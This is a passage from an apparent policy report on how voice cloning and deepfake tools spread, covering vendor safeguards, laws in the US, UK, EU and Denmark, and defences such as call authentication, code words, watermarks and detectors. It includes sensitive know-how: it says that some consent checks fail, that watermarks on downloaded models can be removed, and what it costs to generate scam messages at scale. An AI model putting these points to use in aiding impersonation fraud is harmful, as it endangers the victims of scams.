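The most detailed later test covers only Speechify. Students at UCLA's law school ran it for a campaign group. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) presents the results to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. The students cloned the voices of one private person and one public figure. They used cloned and ready-made voices to read scripts based on known scams, including a call from a grandchild in jail, and had a clone of Biden's voice repeat the New Hampshire robocall word for word. The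 complaint alleges that the company now asks users to read a set text aloud, that this check doesn't work, and that nothing filters what a cloned voice can say.

These are allegations from an organisation that wants regulators to act, and the complaint doesn't report how many attempts failed. But they come 16 months after Consumer Reports named Speechify as one of the four, and they suggest that the publicity changed how the safeguards look more than how well they work. Speechify's price may be a bigger obstacle than its safeguards. Its cheapest plan with cloning costs $19 a month, and the complaint alleges that the company charges the full year's $228 upfront.

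### Eleven days of VibeVoice

Vendors that keep a model on their own computers can change their rules overnight. Microsoft had less control over VibeVoice, a free, open model it released on 25 August 2025 that could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. The Decoder reported that every recording carried a spoken notice and a hidden watermark. On 5 September, Microsoft removed the code because people had used it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). The company didn't describe the misuse.

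Users had posted a public copy by 4 September, the day before that notice. By 6 September, its maintainers were promising tools for fine-tuning the model, which would have made the copy more useful than the version Microsoft had withdrawn.

Microsoft first explained that it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", according to a saved copy of the page (Microsoft, 2025). No developer can meet that standard with software that people run on their own machines. Microsoft now states on the page only that it removed the code.

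Microsoft also removed only part of VibeVoice. In July 2026, its Hugging Face page still offered the smaller speech model and showed about 35,000 downloads for it. Users could therefore get the weights from Microsoft and the code from third parties. Deleting the code probably discouraged some newcomers and ended Microsoft's role in supporting them, but it seems to have delayed determined users by hours at most.

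Microsoft released its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, in December 2025 with a set of ready-made voices and restricted custom ones to reduce the risk of deepfakes. OpenAI took a similar approach with its preset voices. The restriction is weaker on a downloaded model, because people can modify the software, but copying a stranger's voice then takes skill and effort rather than just a single clip.

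### Where deepfake users went

With face swaps, removals mainly targeted communities. Reddit removed r/deepfakes in February 2018, and MrDeepFakes opened eight days later. In 2020 and much of 2021, MrDeepFakes was less than a tenth as active as r/deepfakes had been at its peak. Some of that drop must reflect fading novelty, but people who had stumbled on deepfakes while browsing Reddit now had to seek out a pornography site. By late 2023, however, MrDeepFakes had hundreds of thousands of public profiles. Reddit's ban seems to have delayed the growth of a large community but not prevented it.

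MrDeepFakes closed after a service provider withdrew. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* found that requests then increased on 4chan. Someone who wants a single fake picture can post a photograph there and wait, but 4chan is a poorer replacement for people who want to learn to make deepfakes. MrDeepFakes was the best-known place to learn, with guides, shared sets of celebrity pictures and moderators who answered beginners' questions. People who downloaded DeepFaceLab before the site closed still have the software.

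Google banned the training of deepfakes on Colab, its service for running programs on Google's computers. Forum members without a good graphics card had relied on free cloud computing, so a ban like this affects beginners and people with little money. Experienced users had their own cards, and later tools worked from a single photograph, so users no longer had to train anything.

Civitai, the site where users had shared tens of thousands of models of celebrities, banned models of real people after payment companies put pressure on it. Few companies process card payments, and a commercial site can't easily do without them, so they have more power over a host than its critics or users do. The ban could keep new users from finding a model through the site's search page, and it removed an audience for people who made new ones, but it didn't affect the millions of copies that users had already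 downloaded. Volunteers who trade files for free on a message board don't need a payment company, so the same pressure wouldn't work on them.

### Computing power and data as accidental chokepoints

The longest delay in voice cloning came from a lack of public training data, rather than from any measure to prevent misuse. In 2018, Google used private voice searches to make clones that sounded far more like the people they copied than anything an outsider could make with public recordings. A free model of similar quality took about three and a half years to appear. A shortage of skilled people working on the problem explains part of the delay, but no deliberate restriction on VALL-E, Voicebox or Voice Engine lasted nearly as long.

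The shortage was of clean studio recordings, not of recorded speech in general. Wang and colleagues write that earlier systems needed such recordings and got worse when researchers trained them on material from the internet. VALL-E worked despite being trained on noisy audiobooks with error-filled automatic transcripts. Once a method could use ordinary recordings, developers could train on audiobooks, podcasts and online video, and one company could no longer control the supply. A research result can remove this kind of chokepoint even if nobody releases the scarce material.

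A lack of training data still limits cloning in some languages and speaking styles. X-Voice's clones in Swedish and Japanese scored far below real recordings in 2026, and some leading free models still failed on clips of casual conversation. Speakers of less-recorded languages therefore have some protection, which will shrink as more recordings are collected.

The need for computing power did less to slow the spread. Few amateurs in 2023 could afford the data-centre cards that Microsoft used to train VALL-E, which helps to explain why the first copies of it were trained on so little speech. But six gaming cards were enough to train *CLEAR*, and running a finished model takes far less. The Decoder reports that Chatterbox, a free model from Resemble AI, runs nearly in real time with 5 to 6 gigabytes of graphics memory. To keep computing power away from people who clone voices, a government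 would have to restrict ordinary gaming computers.

Resemble AI, which did best on safeguards in the Consumer Reports test, checks its customers' consent on its own website, but it has also published a free model that anyone can run without asking permission.

### The case that the restrictions failed

By late 2026, free models matched or exceeded what Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had held back, and people could run one in a browser. Even ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes expressive, natural-sounding voice AI as "widely available". Lajka had already reported in February 2023 that paywalls were ineffective because free software had the same abilities, and Hafiz Malik of the University of Michigan told her that nobody could reverse the technology's spread.

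The restrictions were also uncoordinated. OpenAI withheld voice cloning from the public, but ElevenLabs sold it. Descript checked for consent, but Play.ht didn't. Microsoft declined to release VALL-E 2 in 2024, saying it was research, but released VibeVoice for free as research the next year. A fraudster could use whichever company was least cautious, so tightening the average policy has almost no effect on what the most motivated people can do.

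Very strict vendors may also have pushed their worst customers to free software, where nobody can investigate them because they leave no payment records or traceable audio. There are no figures on how many have moved.

### The case that they bought time and kept people out

Small obstacles stop most people, who are not determined fraudsters. Tortoise was free for most of a year before ElevenLabs launched, but it didn't produce a wave of fake celebrity recordings comparable to the one that followed ElevenLabs' launch. The two tools differed in speed and probably in quality, but also in how much skill they required. If the steps that ElevenLabs removed had kept casual users out, steps that a company adds back should keep some of them out too. Technical help was the largest topic of discussion on MrDeepFakes, which suggests that many people who wanted to make a deepfake struggled even with free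 software and people willing to teach them.

A delay of months can also be useful, but only if someone uses the time to prepare. Withholding VALL-E may have delayed free models of its quality by between seven and 20 months, during which most good cloning was done through companies that could refuse a customer or keep a record. OpenAI urged banks to use the time to stop accepting voices as proof of identity, and it had been showing policymakers the technology since the summer of 2023.

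The clearest numbers are on visibility, and they show a drop in activity after Reddit's ban. When a forum shrinks, fewer beginners learn to make deepfakes, and a victim's classmates or colleagues come across fewer videos. Much of the harm from sexual deepfakes comes from people seeing them, so making them harder to find prevents some of that harm even when the tools stay just as good. Reducing visibility does little to prevent fraud, because the scammer uses the clone on only one person.

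ElevenLabs could settle part of the dispute with its records from early 2023, which should show how many voices users cloned each day before and after it asked for payment details, and how many abuse reports it received. If abuse fell sharply and ordinary use fell only slightly, that would be strong evidence that light controls work, at least while the free alternatives were still slow and awkward to use.

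## 2019 to 2026: laws and defences against cloned voices and faces

A company's safeguards achieve little when a rival sells the same tool without them, whereas a law can bind every company in a country. But until 2026, most Western laws against cloned voices and faces applied to people who created or shared a harmful fake, or to the platforms and telephone companies that carried it, and not to the makers of the tools.

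### State laws, Chinese labels and the Biden robocall

American states were the first to pass laws, before cheap voice cloning existed. Their early laws dealt mainly with sexual fakes and misleading clips of election candidates, and applied to the people who made or spread them. Laws on the commercial use of a person's voice or face were rarer. According to *Deepfakes*, a post on the intellectual-property blog The IPKat, courts mostly handled such cases under existing rights, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act is one of the few exceptions.

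China requires the companies that run the tools to identify artificial content and reduce the risk that people mistake it for real. These duties come from its rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for generated or altered media, and from later rules on labelling. The European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) contrasts this approach with South Korea's, which relies more on criminal law.

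In January 2024, a robocall in the United States imitated Joe Biden's voice. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, responded within days by ruling unanimously that existing restrictions on robocalls cover cloned voices.

The penalties, however, were for the false telephone number, not the cloned voice. The calls displayed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party official who knew nothing about them. In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the FCC fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, with one commissioner dissenting. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls onto the telephone network and vouched for the number, settled for $1 million after the FCC proposed a fine of $2 million. Neither penalty was against ElevenLabs, whose software made the voice. The FCC accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of breaking the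 robocall law, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for AI-based deepfake robocalls* (2024). If Kramer had used the same cloned voice with his own number, the FCC would have needed a different case against him.

### Forty-eight hours to remove a picture

Under the Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, people who publish intimate images without the subject's consent can face criminal penalties, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request or pay up to $53,088 per violation (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

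The FTC (2026), which enforces the platform duties, wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit and X, before the deadline. It then sent warnings to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. In September it published instructions for people whose requests a platform had ignored.

The law does not apply to the makers of cloning tools, and victims have to find a picture before they can ask for its removal. Platforms must also delete "known identical copies". This works well against a single leaked photograph, but someone with a face-cloning program can make a slightly different picture in minutes, and the victim may have to file another request.

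Congress may go further. The bill in Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* would create a way to report AI deepfakes for removal. A few senators raised free-speech concerns but thought they could resolve them before a full vote.

### Britain, Minnesota and the EU turn to the tools

In the summer of 2025, Britain's Parliament passed a law making it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult or to ask someone else to create one. According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), the government brought the offence into force only in February 2026, more than half a year later, after the controversy over Grok.

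The Crime and Policing Act followed in April 2026. It criminalises making, adapting or supplying "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. It also gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images and makes individuals criminally liable for failures to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. Together with the earlier offence, British law now covers people who make the tools, people who use them and platforms. The Act takes effect on 29 June 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), though individual sections can start later, as the 2025 offence did.

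Deciding which tools to ban is difficult. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* refers to any tool or service that "can generate or facilitate the generation of" such images. Read literally, this could cover a general image generator with open weights. Minnesota's ban on nudification technology has already faced this kind of objection. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block it in July 2026. The technology writer Mike Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for the apps or for xAI, but he considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A narrower ban would be easier to defend in court and would still cover the websites that sell fake nudes.

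The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply a generator to mark its output in a form that software can read. Deployers, roughly the organisations and professionals who use the generator, must tell their audience that a deepfake is artificial, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

Both duties applied from 2 August 2026. A late amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), but barely changed the labelling rules. The only labelling extension gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) describes. The amendment also banned "nudifier" apps from December 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*.

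### Denmark's bill keeps slipping

Denmark proposes to give everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of their own face and voice. The bill would make it illegal to publish one without consent, with exceptions for satire and social criticism. People who share these fakes would face no fine or prison sentence, although victims might be able to claim compensation. According to the political agreement behind the bill, published by the Danish Ministry of Culture, the main purpose is to trigger the EU rules that require platforms to act against illegal content.

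Denmark's ban on sharing AI copies of people was to take effect on 31 March 2026, according to the first draft of the bill on the website of the Folketing, the Danish parliament. A later version moved the date to 1 July. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill only on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had turned a photograph from her own profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She expects the line between satire and abuse to be hard to draw, and would leave it to the courts.

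### How far the law trailed the tools

The natural starting point for voices is January 2023, when ElevenLabs opened its service. A reasonable starting point for sexual images is November 2023, by which time face swappers that needed only one photograph were widely used.

| Measure | Who it binds | Position in early December 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on cloned voices | Callers | Issued in early 2024 | 1 year |
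| Take It Down Act, criminal part | People who post images | Passed in May 2025 | 1½ years |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | Platforms | Enforced since May 2026 | 2½ years |
| UK offence of creating sexual deepfakes | Users | In force since February 2026 | 2¼ years |
| UK offence of supplying nudification tools | Toolmakers | Passed in April 2026 | Almost 2½ years |
| EU ban on nudifier apps | Toolmakers | In force since December 2026 | 3 years |
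| EU duty to mark output | Toolmakers | In force since August 2026 for new systems, December for older ones | 3½ to almost 4 years |
| Danish bill | Mainly platforms | Before parliament | Almost 4 years at the earliest |

The FCC acted fastest because it could apply an existing law. The lags for sexual images would be nearly six years longer if measured from FakeApp, the packaged face-swapping program of January 2018. That starting point is arguably fairer for celebrities, who had enough pictures available for the older method to work. For a private person with a few photographs online, the danger became serious only with the later tools.

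Most of these laws do little about scam calls. A phone scammer publishes nothing that a platform could remove and will not disclose that the voice is artificial. Fraud was a crime long before voice cloning, so the main gap was in practical defences rather than in the law.

### One call, from the recording to the wire transfer

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe the path to harm as a chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Withholding a model or screening customers acts on the first two links. Adaptation takes those as given and acts on the rest:

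- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder to attempt, or more costly for the person attempting it.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed.
- Remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that restrictions on an AI system become less practical as training costs fall and more developers can build it, and that they block good uses along with bad ones. Both points apply to voice cloning. Their framework is a way of generating ideas, and they make no claim about how well any particular measure works.

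The call to Deborah Del Mastro, whose supposedly kidnapped daughter was at work, is a good test. The test assumes that the voice was a clone and that the initial harm occurred when she believed it.

Before that moment, the caller needed a recording of the daughter and the mother's number. Arshad reports that scammers can take voice samples from videos on Instagram and TikTok, so families could post less. But many people would have to give up something they enjoy to prevent a rare crime. The threat of prosecution, another form of avoidance, was probably weak here because the money went abroad. Police in Martinez were investigating, but Del Mastro did not expect to get the money back.

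Call authentication could also have made the attempt harder, in principle. The system that American carriers use, known as STIR/SHAKEN, works in three steps:

1. The carrier where a call begins checks whether its customer has the right to use the number on display.
2. It attaches a digital signature stating how sure it is.
3. The recipient's carrier checks the signature and can block the call or warn the customer.

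The signature is only as reliable as the carrier's check. In the Biden robocall, Lingo had confirmed a nonexistent link between its customer and Sullivan's number. Its settlement required it to hire a senior manager who understood the system, according to CyberScoop. Even perfect authentication verifies only the number, not the voice. Del Mastro's call came from a number she did not know, so a valid signature would not have helped her. The system would help much more if a scammer displayed the daughter's own number.

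Kimberly Hyun, the voice researcher, recommends a code word that only the two family members know. A scammer who has only a few seconds of recorded sobbing cannot supply it. But the code word only works if the family has agreed on it beforehand, and a scammer can say that the hostage is too upset to talk. The caller's order not to speak also kept Del Mastro from testing the story or getting advice.

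Calling back on a known number is more reliable, because it requires no preparation and works as well against a perfect clone as against a bad one. It eventually exposed this fraud, when Del Mastro could not find her daughter at the promised meeting place and rang her. The Arup worker could also have phoned the chief financial officer before paying. But a frightened person has to think of calling back, and a scammer will try to keep the victim on the line.

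A payment delay could have saved her money even after she believed the voice. The deception lasted five hours. If the transfer companies had held any first payment to a new recipient for 24 hours, she would have had at least 19 hours left to cancel when she discovered the truth. Such a hold would also delay money sent in real emergencies, and scammers would look for a faster way to be paid. A rule that applied only to large transfers might have missed hers, because she sent the money from several places.

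None of these defences requires anyone to recognise a fake voice, which makes them likely to last as the fakes improve.

### When a bank uses a voice as a password

Some banks have identified telephone customers by voice. The computer turns the caller's speech into a speaker embedding, compares it with one on file, and accepts the caller if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects more customers who have a cold or a bad line.

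Cloning breaks this compromise because clones from the best free models now score about as high for likeness as a second real recording of the same person, so a threshold that lets customers in is likely to let clones in too. A bank can add a separate test for artificial speech, but then its security depends on that test. Customers whose banks still accept a voice bear the risk without having chosen it. In March 2024, OpenAI advised banks to stop relying on voices. Asking customers to confirm in their banking app instead would avoid the problem.

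### What a watermark can prove

An audio watermark is a pattern too quiet to hear that a computer can find. In a simple version, a secret key generates a long random sequence *w* of the numbers +1 and −1. The generator adds a faint copy, of strength *a*, to the samples *x* of the speech:

*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *a* *w*ᵢ

To look for the mark, someone with the key multiplies the recording by the same sequence and takes the average over all *N* samples:

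*c* = (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ *w*ᵢ

The speech has no relation to the random sequence, so its contributions mostly cancel and leave an error of about σ/√*N*, where σ is the typical size of a speech sample. The contributions of the mark all have the same sign and average to *a*. The mark therefore stands out from chance by

(*a*/σ) · √*N* standard deviations.

If a mark is one hundredth as strong as the speech and the recording has 24,000 samples per second, ten seconds contain 240,000 samples. The mark then stands out by 0.01 × √240,000 ≈ 4.9 standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. One second gives only 1.5, which is too little to be sure. A telephone line makes detection harder because it discards the higher frequencies and whatever part of the mark they carried. Newer systems train neural networks to place marks that survive such processing.

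Watermarking works while the generator stays on a company's own computers. A user who downloads the model controls the program, and can delete any separate code that adds the mark. If the developer has trained the mark into the weights, further training may weaken it. The user can also choose one of the many models that never had a mark. Microsoft had no way to make people keep VibeVoice's hidden watermark once they were running copies of the code.

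The EU duty has the same limit. It binds the company that supplies the generator, but it won't stop a fraudster from stripping out the mark. It should still be useful for the large amount of artificial speech and video that people make with ordinary commercial products and have no reason to disguise. A watermark is good evidence that a recording is artificial, but the lack of one is no evidence that it is real. To show that a recording is real, Bernardi and colleagues point to content provenance, which attaches a verifiable record to genuine media when someone captures or edits it. This could suit a news photograph, but a call from a relative on a borrowed telephone would have no such record.

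### Why detectors disappoint

A detector looks for traces that a generator leaves by accident, rather than a deliberate mark. Engineers train it to tell real recordings from artificial ones. It may learn to recognise the faint buzz of one vocoder or the unnatural pauses of one language model, and so can miss fakes from a new generator that produces neither. Telephone compression can also erase the traces in a fake and add distortions to a real voice.

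A low error rate in a laboratory can therefore be misleading. Google's error rate of just under 3 percent in 2018, for example, came from a system trained on samples of every clone. A bank would need to know the error rate on real telephone calls, for generators its detector was not trained on.

Even a 3 percent error rate would be too high for many uses. A bank might receive a million calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice. A detector that misjudges 3 percent of both cloned and real voices would catch 97 of the clones, but it would also flag 29,997 of the 999,900 honest callers. Only one alarm in about 310 would be correct, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. The same detector is much more useful to an investigator with a single suspicious recording, because the chance of a fake is already high and an expert can look for other evidence.

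### How the warning time was spent

ElevenLabs launched its service about four and a half years after Google's paper on cloning a voice from five seconds of audio, and almost six years after Lyrebird's demonstration in 2017. Bernardi and colleagues describe successful adaptation as a repeating cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it works. People, including Google's own researchers, identified the risk from voice cloning almost at once.

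Very little of what followed reached the last stage before 2023. The FCC's ruling, OpenAI's advice to banks and every law in the table came after ElevenLabs launched its cheap service. By then, China had already written its deep-synthesis rules, European legislators were working on the AI Act, and several American states had passed their first laws. But these dealt mostly with labels, elections and sexual images, and did nothing to prepare a family for a call from a cloned voice. The cheapest defences needed no new invention. In 2018, anyone could have advised families to agree on a code word, or told banks to plan for the end of voice identification.

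Waiting to prepare was arguably reasonable. In 2018 nobody knew whether good cloning was two years away or twenty, and reported losses from family-emergency scams have stayed small since it arrived, so the lack of preparation may have done less harm than one would expect. That argument is much weaker for banks, which had specialists to warn them and could have made the change gradually.

Misuse of face cloning began with the first amateur videos, so there was hardly any warning. The United States then took more than seven years to pass a federal law against publishing such material.

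## How long each step took and how far the cost fell

ElevenLabs opened its service in January 2023, years after Lyrebird's and Google's first samples but in the same month as Microsoft's VALL-E. People therefore had either years or less than a month to prepare for cheap voice cloning, depending on which of these is taken as the starting point.

### Voice: twelve months, seven months or six years

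| Date | Milestone | Months since Lyrebird | Months since Google's paper | Months since VALL-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Lyrebird demonstrates cloning from a minute of audio | 0 | – | – |
| June 2018 | Google demonstrates cloning from five seconds | 14 | 0 | – |
| June 2019 | Corentin Jemine publishes code for Google's method | 26 | 12 | – |
| December 2021 | YourTTS, a free model, probably matches Google's likeness | 56 | 42 | – |
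| January 2023 | Microsoft demonstrates VALL-E | 69 | 55 | 0 |
| January 2023 | ElevenLabs opens its cheap service | 69 | 55 | 0 |
| August 2023 | A trained copy of VALL-E X is free to download | 76 | 62 | 7 |
| By September 2024 | A free copy matches VALL-E's automatic scores | 89 | 75 | 20 |
| October 2024 | Listeners rate F5-TTS, a free model, almost level with real recordings | 90 | 76 | 21 |

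The lags of 12 and seven months have the firmest dates. Jemine defended his thesis on 26 or 27 June 2019, and Plachtaa logged the release of the VALL-E X copy on 14 August 2023. But these lags measure only the time until a free program worked, not the time until one matched the original's quality.

The time it took for a free model of comparable quality to appear is harder to measure. For Google's system it was about 42 months, but this relies on scores from separate listening tests. For VALL-E it was seven to 20 months, depending on whether the VALL-E X copy, which has no published scores, was good enough to count.

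Other free models fall between those dates. By February 2024, 13 months after VALL-E, *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) described a free model, StyleTTS 2, as producing excellent speech after training on only 245 hours of recordings. However, the model tended to lose the target's accent, which matters a great deal in a clone. The lag could be negative, because James Betker's Tortoise had been free since spring 2022, before VALL-E. He ran no listening test, so there is no good way to tell how Tortoise compares with the other models.

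VALL-E's quality is also uncertain. *NaturalSpeech 2* (2023), which presents a rival system, tested 16 samples from Microsoft's demonstration page, half of them of audiobook readers and half of speakers with varied accents. Listeners gave VALL-E 3.53 for likeness and real recordings 4.09, a gap of 0.56. In Microsoft's own test, the gap averaged 0.30 across the same two groups. If the larger gap is right, free models had less to match and may have matched it long before September 2024. By then, *StyleTTS-ZS* (2024) was listing VALL-E as a "previous state-of-the-art" system, so the free copy had caught up with a model that researchers had already surpassed.

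The long lags include the time it took to develop convincing clones, while the short ones measure only how quickly others caught up. In 2018 nobody could clone a voice convincingly from a short clip, and most of the 55 months between Google's paper and ElevenLabs' launch went into making the clones better. When a convincing system did appear, a company was already selling something similar, and others matched it within months.

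So the short lags are the right ones for estimating how long a dangerous capability takes to spread, while the long ones show how much warning society had, because the early samples made the danger clear even though they were too poor to misuse. Once the technology was good enough, misuse followed almost immediately. Understanding AI reports that users of the message board 4chan started using ElevenLabs' software to imitate celebrities voicing hate speech in January 2023, at most eight days after its launch.

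Spread may be speeding up, since it took 42 months for Google's system and 20 or fewer for VALL-E, but those are only two cases. Far more people were working on speech by 2023, and they no longer needed private recordings.

### Faces: weeks to a program, years to a single photograph

| Date | Milestone | Time since the first amateur swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Face2Face changes a filmed person's expression live | – |
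| Late 2017 | A Reddit user posts pornographic face swaps | 0 |
| January 2018 | FakeApp packages the method | Weeks |
| 2018 | The code of DeepFaceLab appears | A year at most |
| By 2020 | Phone apps make simple fakes | Three years at most |
| February 2023 | Cheap websites turn a photograph and a voice sample into a talking lecturer | Just over five years |
| By November 2023 | Face swappers that need one photograph are in wide use | Six years at most |

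For face swaps, a packaged program and comparable quality both arrived after about the same number of weeks, and misuse began immediately.

FakeApp appeared up to two years after Face2Face, but the comparison is poor because Face2Face did not swap faces. A better comparison starts with the 2017 laboratory system that put new words in Barack Obama's mouth, using 17 hours of footage. Ethan Mollick's fake lecture of February 2023 needed only a photograph and about a minute of speech, and LAist reports that it cost him $11 in total, including $5 for the voice.

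That is a lag of between five and six years, though nobody compared the two systems directly. Mollick himself called the results "not completely convincing". The Obama video probably looked better, but its makers could not have produced a video of someone who had only one photograph online.

### What a minute of speech costs

A fair price comparison needs a fixed task, such as one minute of convincing speech in a named person's voice. A minute is about 1,000 characters of text, according to ElevenLabs. For someone who wants *m* minutes, the cost of each is

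cost per minute = (*S* + *w h*) / *m* + *c*

where *S* is the price of setting up the voice, *h* the user's hours of work, *w* the value of an hour, and *c* the price of each minute once the voice exists. The cost of training the model is not in the formula. The developer pays it once and then recovers it from customers or gives the model away.

Respeecher's lowest possible fee in early 2023 was $1,000. A customer who wanted one minute of speech would pay $1,000 for that minute, but if the same fee covered an hour, each minute would cost about $17.

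ElevenLabs charged $5 a month at that time. A price page from March 2025, ElevenLabs' *API Pricing*, still shows $5, which bought about 30 minutes:

$5 / 30 = 17 cents a minute

A customer who made only one minute still paid the full $5. In April 2024, Resemble AI charged $0.006 a second, or 36 cents a minute. The first 1,000 seconds each month and three cloned voices were free, so a single minute cost nothing.

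By November 2026, the same plan from ElevenLabs cost $6 for about 30 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, slightly more than before. Developers who connect their own software pay 8 cents a minute for the company's best model and 4 cents for a faster one. Competitors charge even less. In June 2026, Inworld announced speech starting at about $10 per million characters, or one cent a minute. Async's *Ship fast. Pay fair* advertises speech with cloning included starting at $0.50 an hour, or 0.8 cents a minute.

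The cost of a free model depends on its speed. At the speeds that Xu and colleagues measured on an RTX 4090 gaming card, a minute of speech takes F5-TTS about 4 seconds, OmniVoice 12 and the larger Qwen3-TTS 105. Suppose that the computer draws 600 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. For Qwen3-TTS the bill is

105 s × 0.6 kW / 3,600 × 20 cents = 0.35 cents

and for OmniVoice it is 0.04 cents. Renting the card at an assumed 50 cents an hour would raise those figures to 1.5 and 0.2 cents.

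| Route | Setting up the voice | Each minute after that | The user's labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respeecher, early 2023 | At least $1,000 per project | Part of the fee | Several weeks, and an actor |
| ElevenLabs, March 2025 | $5 a month | 17 cents if the customer uses the whole allowance | Minutes |
| Resemble AI, April 2024 | Free | 36 cents, after 1,000 free seconds | Minutes |
| ElevenLabs, November 2026 | $1, then $6 a month | 4 to 20 cents | Minutes |
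| Async, 2026 | Free | 0.8 cents, after 10 free minutes | Minutes |
| Free model on the user's own gaming computer, 2026 | Free | Under half a cent | An hour or more for a beginner |

Almost all of the fall was in the cost of setting up a particular person's voice, which had been thousands of dollars. Generating speech was already cheap in 2022, when large cloud companies charged about $16 per million characters, or 1.6 cents a minute, for natural-sounding stock voices. That is less than ElevenLabs charges now.

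The ranking changes when the user's time is counted. At $30 an hour, Mollick's eight minutes cost $4, nearly as much as his subscription. A beginner who spends two hours installing a free model has used $60 worth of time to save $5. For a single recording, the free model is the most expensive modern option, unless the user finds one that runs in a browser.

The price per minute makes little difference to someone planning one fraudulent call, but it matters a great deal to large operations. A company or criminal group that wanted 100,000 one-minute messages would pay $8,000 at ElevenLabs' standard usage price and about $830 at Async's. OmniVoice, running on one gaming card, would take two weeks to generate them and use about $40 of electricity. ElevenLabs has cut its usage prices more than once. One cut, announced in *We've reduced our costs, and we're sharing the savings with you*, halved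 the price of its Turbo models.

Detecting fake audio has not become cheap in the same way. By August 2026, Resemble AI's price page no longer listed a price for generating speech. The company charged $2.10 a minute ($0.035 a second) to check audio for fakes, or 90 cents a minute for customers who also paid a monthly fee of at least $280. Without the monthly fee, checking a minute of speech cost 26 times as much as generating a minute with ElevenLabs' best model.

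### A model of falling training costs

Prices tell us what users pay, but they don't explain who can afford to build a model in the first place. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple account. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing. The hardware of the day turns the money into a number of operations, *b*, and the algorithms of the day turn those operations into performance, *p*:

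*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*)

*p* = *f*ₐ(*b*) = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Over time, better hardware provides more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each operation. Pilz and colleagues call the combination compute efficiency.

Their main example is a program that sorts photographs into categories. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train one to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5, a fall of at least 200 times. The long-run trends that they cite nearly reproduce this figure. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, which gives a factor of four over the period. Advances in algorithms halved the computing needed about every nine months:

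2^(48/9) ≈ 40

Together, these make training about 160 times cheaper. Algorithms account for ten times as much of the improvement as hardware.

When compute efficiency improves, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys a better model (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large company, a smaller one and an individual. The large company reaches a new capability first. Later the smaller company can afford it, and eventually so can the individual, but by then the large company has moved on to something better. Under these assumptions, a capability spreads to everyone while the leaders stay ahead.

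Followers catch up when performance nears a ceiling, because the performance effect fades while the access effect continues. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more on them gains almost nothing. A ceiling can also be practical rather than technical. A voice-controlled device that only has to recognise a few commands does not improve when its software learns rare words.

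### How close voice cloning is to the ceiling

English voice cloning fits this pattern well. As early as January 2023, listeners' ratings in one of the tests by Wang and colleagues showed no statistically significant difference in naturalness between VALL-E and real recordings of speakers with varied accents. The cloned voices still fell short in how closely they resembled the speakers.

By 2026, several free models scored at least as high as real recordings for likeness in the English listening test by Xu and colleagues. Qwen3-TTS and MOSS-TTS matched the recordings, while Fish Audio S2 (4.37) and the first-stage version of X-Voice (4.40) scored above them. Fish Audio S2 was trained on over twenty times as much speech as X-Voice, but these listeners did not rate it higher.

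Models still have plenty of room to improve in Latvian, where real recordings scored 4.62, X-Voice 3.76 and Fish Audio S2 only 1.20. A developer with better Latvian recordings could still take a clear lead. The ceiling is specific to each language and kind of speech, so a claim that free models have caught up should specify both.

Chen and colleagues trained VALL-E 2 on different amounts of speech. Automatic likeness scores kept rising with more data, but the best score for sound quality came from a smaller amount. They suggest that a model of limited size loses some sound quality as it gains likeness and reliability.

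### Where the savings came from

Cheaper computing power made the smallest contribution we can identify. In 2017, a new algorithm made WaveNet about 2,900 times faster. Hardware alone, doubling in speed every two years, would have taken 23 years to produce the same gain.

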